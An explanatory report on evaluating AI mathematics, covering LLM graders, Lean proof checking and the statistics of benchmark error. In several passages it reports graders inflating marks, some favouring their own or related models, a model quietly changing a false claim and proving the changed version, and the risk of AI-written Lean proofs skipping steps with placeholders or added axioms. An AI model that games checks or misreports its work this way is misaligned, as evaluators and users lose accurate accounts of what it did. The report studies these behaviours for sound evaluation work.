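Gilbert compares the situation to drug companies sponsoring researchers or designing trials. First Proof reduced the risk by choosing the problems and running the systems itself. It also required second-round problem contributors to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. The published rule doesn't cover referees, and it can't remove the prospect of a job afterwards.

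Blinding also made it harder for referees to favour a donor, since they would first have had to work out which solution was the donor's. The editors knew this, and they made the final decisions in the second round. They followed the referees in all 22 cases where the summaries show that the referees agreed. The reports are public, so anyone who suspects favouritism can compare each decision with the referees' reasons.

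## Using language models and proof checkers as graders

The second round of First Proof needed 30 mathematicians to referee 39 solutions. Evaluators can't recruit enough experts to mark thousands of proofs, so they have tried using language models or programs that check formal proofs instead.

### What an LLM grader receives

An LLM grader always receives the problem and the solution to be marked. It may also receive a reference solution, a rubric and an example of a marked solution. It replies with a mark and usually a justification. Grading is much harder without a reference solution, because the grader has to work out a correct solution itself first.

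Evaluators test a grader by having experts mark the same solutions and measuring how closely the two sets of marks agree, using statistics such as weighted kappa. They also check whether the grader inflates some models' marks more than others', since that can change the ranking.

### Three graders on USAMO 2025

Petrov and colleagues had three language models re-mark USAMO 2025 solutions that people had already marked. Each model received the rubric, a verified solution and an example evaluation. These are some of the average totals out of 42.

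| Model that wrote the solutions | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

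The largest inflation was by a factor of about 22, when o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points and people gave them 0.9. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which people had ranked near the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simple solutions were easier for the model graders to interpret, and that o3-mini gave two other models lower marks because their solutions were chaotic or contained several attempts.

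The marks from o4-mini were much closer to the human ones, but it gave solutions by OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the human marks justified. On average, it raised the totals of the four OpenAI models by about 8.5 points and those of the other seven by about 2.8. It also ranked itself first, although people ranked it fourth. Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's models 8.1% more points than the human marks justified, while o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. Since o3-mini is also an OpenAI model, a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps something about the way these models write raised o4-mini's marks.

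### MathArena's procedure for USAMO 2026

A year later, Dekoninck and colleagues used language models to help mark USAMO 2026, with several precautions against these biases.

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions. Some drafts ruled out even minor variations on a valid approach, so the team substantially revised most of them by hand.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof in one format without changing the mathematics, so that presentation would have less influence on the marks.
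3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked every proof out of seven. They could run code to check calculations.
4. If the three marks were close, the program took the lowest. Otherwise each grader read all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the program took the lowest of the new marks.
5. People reviewed every solution by hand, with the graders' explanations to help them.

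Because of a bug, the team counted marks as close if they were within two points of each other. It recommends a one-point margin for future tests.

Taking the lowest mark makes sense only if graders' wrong marks are mostly too high, as the team had found. If instead each of the three graders independently gave the right mark 80% of the time, one point too many 10% of the time and one point too few 10% of the time, no grader would be biased, but the lowest mark would be too low for 27% of proofs (1 − 0.9³).

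This table compares the marks after human review with the automated ones, as percentages of full marks.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Three graders combined | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

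The combined marks and GPT-5.4's own marks were both within a percentage point of the final ones. The other two graders gave the weaker proofs marks that were too high. Gemini overmarked its own proofs by 11 points but Claude's by 19, so self-preference doesn't explain its errors. Small problems with the wording of the rubrics often caused grading errors, which the team says were a major cause of disagreement between human and automated marks.

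This close agreement is partly because the reviewers read the graders' explanations, so their marks weren't independent. On the two geometry problems, many solutions ran to pages of algebra, and the reviewers also assumed that the three graders had together found every error. They mainly checked that the graders had penalised the same errors consistently. These problems carry a third of the marks, and an error in a solution that all three graders missed would probably have gone unpenalised in the final scores.

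The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 98.2%, or about 41.2 points out of 42. OpenAI released it a month after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems. But GPT-5.4 also scored 95.2%, so the high scores don't depend on one model. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that a contest with so few problems can track the field's overall progress but can't reliably compare models.

### Proofs with planted errors

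*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, published in October 2026, gives LLM graders a harder test, using the 48 solutions with planted errors on which two experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.76. The researchers chose a random target mark for each solution and picked errors to match it, so they knew what was wrong with each proof before anyone graded it.

The study covers 20 models, 14 of them in its main comparison with human marks. When given a reference solution and rubric, all 14 stayed below the kappa of 0.70 that some research on automated scoring in education treats as acceptable. Without the reference solution and rubric, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and hallucinated.

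The researchers also trained two small models on flawed proofs that another model had generated. Training raised the larger model's kappa from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a rubric, but both models' kappas stayed below 0.1 without one.

Asking a grader for 16 marks and taking the most common one raised agreement by only about 5% over a single mark. As with human graders, repetition corrects occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. If a grader passes a given flawed proof 20% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts will pass it only 6% of the time. But if the grader passes it 80% of the time, the majority will pass it 94% of the time.

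Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured this effect by having two small models judge their own solutions. They looked at pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. If the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high is p, they split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the verdict changes from one judgement to the next. As the models used more computation for judging, the variance generally kept falling, but the bias soon levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate this trend and estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

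*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* proposes a different way to use repeated judgements. The grader writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, and the same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a defended mark is, from 1 to 5. A bandit algorithm, which is a method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, decides which mark the judge examines next.

The program first tries every mark once. After that, in round t, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

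average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where N_g is how often it has already tried g, and it has rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The second term favours marks that it has tried less often, and c, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how strongly.

For example, suppose that after eight rounds a mark of 3 has the best rating, 0.75, and a mark of 2 has 0.5. In round 9 the program tries 3 again. If the new rating is only 0.25, the average for 3 drops to 0.5, the same as for 2. In round 10 the formula gives 0.88 for 3, which the program has tried twice, and 1.04 for 2, which it has tried once, so it tries 2. The program therefore spends most of its rounds on the plausible marks.

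| Grader | Most common of 16 marks, with the best of three prompts | Bandit method, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figures are weighted kappas. The method helped the weaker graders but not the strongest, and none matched the two experts. With ordinary voting, Kimi K2.5 gave over 2 points too many on average. The bandit method reduced this to 0.2 points, but Kimi's kappa remained low because it still gave many individual proofs the wrong mark.

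Better graders now exist, so 0.66 isn't the limit for language models. GPT-5.4's marks on USAMO 2026 closely matched the human marks, which suggests that a strong model with a carefully revised rubric can do much better, although those proofs may have been easier to mark than ones with deliberately subtle errors. The bandit method also needs a reference solution and a rubric, which new research doesn't have.

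### Marking business cases

There is less evidence on LLM graders outside mathematics. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which items each answer satisfied. The top models satisfied more than 87% of the items on average.

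To check the grading, three people with experience of marking business-school work wrote their own rubrics and marked answers before they saw the automated versions. The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs. Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the answers. This figure comes from only ten answers that all three people marked, and with ten independent pairs of scores it would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The three people often gave the same answer different scores, so a perfect match wasn't possible. They rated 96% of the automated scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable, but they formed that opinion after seeing the scores.

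Patel and colleagues also had graders from three companies mark the same answers. All three ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions. Another weakness of a checklist is that the grader checks only for the listed items, so an answer can satisfy all of them, add a false claim about the company's finances and still get full marks.

### Asking for proofs of false claims

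Evaluators can also design a task so that marking it takes very little mathematical skill. For example, the MathArena benchmark BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false statements. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognise what the model claims to have done.

One early question contains a false claim about Lights Out, a game played on a network of points joined by lines, where pressing a point switches its own light and its neighbours' lights. The claim is that pressing every point is the only way to turn off all the lights if and only if every point has an even number of neighbours and the number of perfect matchings (ways to pair up all the points along lines) is odd. A square is a counterexample, because pressing all four corners is the only solution but the square has two perfect matchings. Most models found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 once gave a supposed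 proof of the claim and twice corrected the claim without saying so.

The current marking scheme has four levels.

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims to prove the false statement | 0 |
| Quietly changes the statement and proves the new version | 1 |
| Admits that it changed the statement, or that it has no complete proof | 2 |
| Identifies the statement as false | 3 |

If the changed statement still contradicts the paper's result, the model gets at most 1 point.

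Dekoninck and colleagues compared the LLM grader with a person on 100 randomly chosen responses, and the two agreed on 95. On review, three of the five disagreements were the person's mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues also had three stronger models regrade the September responses, and each agreed with the original grader at least 96.9% of the time. Most models' scores changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The exception was Muse Spark Open, whose ambiguous answers scored 5 to 7.5 points higher with the new graders.

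The original grader in that comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 26.7% when it took the test, the lowest of 11 models. It could still mark the responses well because marking required no knowledge of the mathematics. The stronger graders gave its answers almost the same score, so it hadn't inflated its own score.

A model that always admits failure would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv. No open model scores higher than that, and Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on the three editions from August to October. To test whether a high score might just reflect excessive caution, the team gave GPT-6.1 Sol two attempts at the true version of each of 53 statements from September.

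| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 |

The model claimed proofs far more often when the statement was true, so it wasn't just refusing to commit. The four responses that got the truth value wrong all answered the same question and relied on a published theorem from 1996 that the new paper had refuted. The test doesn't show whether the 70 claimed proofs of true statements are correct, and someone would have to grade the mathematics to find out.

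### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. His main reason for using it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

In Lean, the claim about sums of odd numbers looks like this:

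`theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2`

This line states that for every natural number n, adding up 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1 gives n². The proof comes after it, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The first four cases alone would not count as a proof, however confidently a model presented them. The kernel's result doesn't depend on the proof's style or on which model wrote it.

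The guarantee covers only the statement as it appears in Lean. If someone writes "for some n" instead of "for every n", the kernel will accept a proof that checks only n = 1. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0, and a formula that relies on ordinary subtraction can mean something its author didn't intend. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company's website, explains that a person therefore has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the conjecture in the paper's title.

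Lean code written by AI needs further checks, because a model could skip a proof with the placeholder `sorry` or add its own axioms and deduce the result from them. The noze article looked for these problems in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The ten main files contained no placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the results also wrote the Lean proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug that affected the soundness of Lean's kernel, so running a second, independent checker is a useful precaution.

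A Lean check doesn't assess whether a proof is clear or original, or whether it cites earlier work properly. It gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap fails the same way as a hopeless one. It also doesn't help a reader understand why a result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself.

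In MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark, models receive a recent research result stated in ordinary language and in Lean, and must prove it in Lean. A team member with Lean experience checks that the two versions match, and a program called Comparator checks that the model hasn't changed the statement. The September 2026 edition has 53 questions. The scores on all three MathArena benchmarks for that month are below.

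| Model | ArXivMath (final answers) | BrokenArXiv (false claims) | ArXivLean (formal proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 36% on ArXivLean, but it may be able to prove more of these results, because a model can know a proof and be unable to write it in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 came first because it is better at programming. The questions are easier than a random sample of research would be. The reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean, because models score close to zero without this selection. About half the questions from August to October came from combinatorics.

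### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly 9% of them.

Checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take about 555 specialists at First Proof's rate of 30 mathematicians for 39 solutions. First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages, while one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

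OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

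None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, but this is weak evidence of how much Lean reduces errors. Xena reports that about 45% of the papers had some code, so a single error was more likely than not to be in a paper without any. The stronger argument for Lean is that its kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main result. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. The Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

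The 199-page paper shows how much work Lean can save when the formal statement matches the claim. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a specialist can compare it with the claim and leave Lean's kernel to check the proof. As of 12 November, according to Xena, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the whole release.

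## Sample size, cost and correcting machine scores by hand

A model that answers 40 of 50 questions correctly scores 80%, but another 50 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, and each answer is simply right or wrong, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

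The standard error of a score of 80% on 50 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. On 500 questions, it is 1.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 40 out of 50, the interval is about 69% to 91%.

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as drawn from an endless supply of similar questions, and the model's true accuracy is its average over that supply. Benchmark writers seldom draw questions at random, so the standard error leaves out any error from how they choose them.

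An evaluator may also have fewer usable questions than the benchmark contains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust instructions and settings on one part of the questions and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so that leaves 40 to 59 to report on, with a standard error of 5 to 6 points for a model that scores 80%.

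### More attempts or more questions

Asking each question several times removes only some of the error. Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts:

(standard error)² = (V + W/K)/n

V is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, W is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts at each question. More attempts reduce the part of the variance that comes from W, but they don't reduce V, which depends on which questions are in the test.

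In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6.

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | 5.0 points |
| 100 questions, four attempts each | 3.5 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited attempts | 2.9 points |
| 400 questions, one attempt each | 2.5 points |

Even unlimited attempts at each of 100 questions give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 400. An evaluator who treats four attempts at each of 100 questions as 400 independent answers will report an error of 2.5 points when the true error is 3.5.

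Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't help. On a true-or-false question, the model then always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero. In Miller's example, this removes the variation between attempts but triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single run stays the same, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. Average accuracy can also change. If the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, its accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

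Related questions count for less than unrelated ones, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in one language will probably fail it in others. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for related questions:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

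SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. A pair adds to the error when the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both.

With real results from Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP therefore gives about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated questions would. Humanity's First Exam needs the same correction, because its 544 questions come in families of four.

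The error also depends on what the evaluator wants the score to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, on all similar questions. With 100 questions and four attempts at each, the standard error in Miller's example is 3.5 points for generalized accuracy but 2.0 for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and choosing them adds no error. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

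NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes a way to get more precise estimates from the same data. Keller and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models to estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each language model is. This method gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the questions.

Evaluators can decide whether to add attempts or questions by comparing how much results vary between attempts at the same question with how much they vary between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about judging logical arguments and one about reading small tables. On the logic task, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so extra attempts would help more there. On the table task, their success varied more from question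 to question, so extra questions would help more.

### Nine out of ten against seven out of ten

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. If r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Let r be the correlation between two models' scores across questions. If each model's overall score has an error of 5 points, the difference between them has an error of 7.1 points when r is 0, but only 5 points when r is 0.5. Many of the same questions are usually hard for both models, so a paired comparison is more precise without needing more questions.

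First Proof's third round shows how little ten problems can establish, even when both systems attempt the same ones. ProofCouncil passed nine and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Only the problems that one system passed and the other failed help show which is better. There were either two of these, both passed by ProofCouncil, or four, of which ProofCouncil passed three.

| GPT-6 Astra's result on the problem that ProofCouncil failed | Only ProofCouncil passed | Only GPT-6 Astra passed | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
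|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Pass | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |

The last column assumes that the systems are equally good, so each of these problems is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Two tosses land the same way half the time, and four tosses split 3–1 or more unevenly in 10 of 16 cases. Researchers usually want the chance of a result this uneven to be below 5% before they call a difference established, and here it is at least 50%.

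The result doesn't show that the systems are equally good either. ProofCouncil calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, so it plausibly has some advantage. First Proof concludes in its press release that extra computing can significantly improve on the results of a single query to the model, but the totals of nine and seven can't establish that.

With ten problems, getting below 5% would take at least six wins and no losses (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%), or at least eight wins and one loss (3.9%). Even ProofCouncil's lead over Siege, which passed three problems, meets that threshold only if ProofCouncil also passed those three. If the pattern in the first row of the table continued, 30 problems would be enough to separate ProofCouncil from GPT-6 Astra. If the pattern in the second row continued, it would take about 50.

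The ranking in the USAMO 2025 study is just as uncertain. Petrov and colleagues compared the models with a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps two models' marks at random and counts how often the shuffled marks differ by as much as the real ones. They then worked out which ranks each model could plausibly hold.

| Model | Average total out of 42 | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 9.1 to 12.6 | 1 to 4 |
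| o4-mini | 8.0 | 1 to 5 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 4 to 11 |
| The other six | 0.9 to 2.0 | 5 to 11 |

Although o4-mini scored four times as many points as Grok 3, the test couldn't rule out that Grok 3 was better. Each model wrote 24 solutions, but they covered only six problems, and nearly all of o4-mini's points came from two of those problems.

An evaluator can work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, the number of questions is:

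n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Miller takes v = 1/9 as a reasonable value and finds that detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 questions. That calculation leaves out variation between attempts. If Miller's earlier value of W = 1/6 applies to both models and each has one attempt, v and the required number of questions are both four times as large.

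GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. The smallest difference a test of that size can reliably detect is about 13 points with one attempt per question and just under 8 with ten. Many published gaps between leading models are smaller than that.

### When a larger test is less accurate

A standard error doesn't include bias, such as a program's habit of rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar notation. The typical total error combines the two:

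typical error = √(bias² + SE²)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. An expert marks its answers to 50 questions without bias, while a program marks its answers to 500 questions but underestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

| Test | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions marked by hand | 0 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 500 questions scored by the program | −10 points | 2.0 points | 10.2 points |
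| 5,000 questions scored by the program | −10 points | 0.6 points | 10.0 points |

The program's test is ten times as large but nearly twice as inaccurate. Adding another 4,500 questions would hardly improve it, because almost all of the error is bias. Its narrow confidence interval also makes it look more trustworthy than it is. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a 95% interval from 66% to 74%, which doesn't include the true score of 80%.

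The program would do better than the expert if its bias were smaller than about 5 points. If it took 10 points off every model's score, it would still rank the models correctly. But its bias can differ between models, as a program's did on PHYBench, so an evaluator can't assume that it cancels out.

### Adding a hand-checked sample

An evaluator can use hand marks to measure the program's bias and then remove it.

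1. The program scores every reply.
2. The evaluator draws some of the replies at random, and an expert marks them without seeing the program's verdicts.
3. For each of these replies, the evaluator subtracts the program's mark from the expert's.
4. The average difference is the correction, which the evaluator adds to the program's overall score.

Suppose the program marks 70% of 500 replies correct, and the expert checks 50 of them. The program wrongly rejected five of these and wrongly accepted none. The expert's score minus the program's is +1 for those five replies and 0 for the other 45, an average of 0.10. The corrected estimate is 70% + 10%, or 80%.

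This estimate has two sources of chance error. The 500 questions are a sample of all similar questions, and the 50 checks are a sample of the 500. With N questions and n checks:

(standard error)² = (variance of correct marks)/N + (1 − n/N) × (variance of differences)/n

The first variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The squared error is 0.16/500 + 0.9 × 0.09/50 = 0.00194, so the standard error is 4.4 points. This combined estimate is more accurate than the program's scores alone or the 50 hand marks alone.

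The gain over hand marking is modest, however, because the expert could get the same precision by marking about 82 replies without the program. A more accurate program would help much more. If it were wrong on only 2% of replies, the error with 50 checks would be 2.6 points, and the expert would have to mark nearly 240 replies by hand to match that.

Extra hand checks also help more than extra questions. Going from 500 questions to 5,000 with the same 50 checks lowers the error only from 4.4 to 4.3 points, while going from 50 checks to 200 lowers it to 2.4.

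### Why the sample must include accepted answers

Checking only the replies that the program rejected can raise the score but not lower it, because it misses wrong replies that the program accepted. In the example, the program rejected 150 replies and accepted 350. If 50 of the rejected replies were correct and 25 of the accepted ones were wrong, the true score would be (350 − 25 + 50)/500, or 75%. An evaluator who checked only the rejected replies would report 80%. The physics audit checked only rejected replies on four of its six benchmarks.

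A sample can also be too small to find wrongly accepted answers. The program would have accepted about 35 of the 50 random replies. Even if none of those 35 turned out to be wrong, up to 8% of all accepted answers could still be wrong, which would take nearly 6 points off the overall score.

Evaluators can improve on a simple random sample by choosing how many accepted and rejected replies to check. If they check 25 of each at random, they have to weight the results by the true proportions, 70% and 30%. In the worked example, this would reduce the standard error from 4.4 points to about 3.1 because more of the checks go to rejected replies, where the mistakes are, but it would leave fewer checks for finding false acceptances. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an algorithm for dividing checks between types of reply, and finds that a sufficiently accurate LLM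 grader with a correction can give a more precise estimate than human marks alone.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians call this design double sampling. It applies a cheap, unreliable measurement to a large sample, and also applies an expensive, accurate one to a random subset of that sample. Survey researchers call the corrected average the difference estimator.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea from averages to medians, regression and other statistics. They also showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the machine makes its predictions. Their basic formula treats the hand-checked cases as a separate sample. If the expert's 50 replies were in addition to the program's 500, the standard error in the example would be 4.7 points.

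A poor grader can make the simple correction less precise than hand marks alone. To prevent this, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the machine's marks by a weight λ:

corrected score = λ × (machine average) + average of (hand mark − λ × machine mark)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine scores. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and the best choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the hand marks alone. In the worked example, the best λ is about two thirds, which would reduce the error from 4.4 points to 3.9.

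Researchers now apply prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to systems that rank documents, where people label individual documents but each score is calculated for a whole query. The International Network also suggests it for tests that use LLM graders.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents free software that applies the correction to common statistical tests. One demonstration compares three models on 80 items each, with 25 human labels. The software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worth using if the squared correlation between its marks and human marks is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The program in the worked example would have a squared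 correlation of 0.58.

Arawjo's simulations show that skipping the correction is unsafe even when an LLM grader agrees closely with people, though many researchers skip it for that reason. For many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent grader has little random error to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference. In one of Arawjo's examples, the researchers combine several graders, keep separate data for validation and have two people mark a random subset, but still get a convincing false result from the uncorrected marks.

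### What the parts cost

Published costs vary enormously.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Building one edition of ArXivMath | About $100 in model calls and one day of human review |
| One model's 24 solutions to USAMO 2025 | $0.42 (QwQ) to $228 (o1-pro) |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on ten First Proof problems, second round | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness on the same ten | $4,799 |
| Refereeing 39 solutions in that round | 30 mathematicians, who met for two days |
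| One formal proof from some recent agent systems | Can exceed $50 |

Paying more for a model run doesn't guarantee a better result. On USAMO 2025, o1-pro cost $228 and averaged 1.2 points, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.91 and averaged 12.6. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, costs for a single problem in First Proof's second round ranged from $8 to $951. The $951 went to ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4, which no system solved.

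Expert time often costs more than running the model. First Proof's second-round meeting took 60 days of mathematicians' time, or about a day and a half per solution. If a day cost $500, refereeing would cost about $7,500 per system, compared with $117 for running ChatGPT. Preparing the problems took expert time too, since contributors had spent months solving some of them.

Model runs are also getting cheaper. Between the second and third rounds, the cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36 and ProofCouncil's from about $3,200 to $1,888. Grading still took about 30 experts two days. The main exceptions are long interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, where a single run can cost over $19,000.

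These prices determine whether a combined design is worthwhile. Suppose it costs $0.50 to run and machine-score a question and $20 for an expert to mark a reply. The worked example, with 500 questions and 50 expert checks, would cost $1,250 and have a standard error of 4.4 points. The same money would pay for about 61 replies marked entirely by hand, with a standard error of 5.1 points. With the program that errs on only 2% of replies, the combined design would have a standard error of 2.6 points for the same price.

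To compare several models, the evaluator needs a separate hand-checked sample for each, because the grader may make different errors on each model's answers. Four models with 50 checks each would take 200 checks, or $4,000 at these prices.

### Matching the design to the question

NIST's guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends that evaluators settle their objectives before choosing a benchmark. According to Executive Gov, the draft also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

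The right number of questions depends on the claim. To show that a model is more than 90% accurate, 29 random questions are enough if it answers every one correctly, because a model with 90% accuracy would get all 29 right less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%). Showing more than 99% accuracy in the same way takes 299 questions. A claim that a model has proved a particular theorem requires a reliable check of that proof rather than a sample of questions.

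| Question | Suitable design | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | The same machine-scored questions for every model, about 1,000 or more for small differences, with a paired comparison | Hand-check a random sample of each model's replies |
| Are models improving? | A machine-scored test with the same questions, settings and grader each time | If anything changes, run an older model on the new version too |
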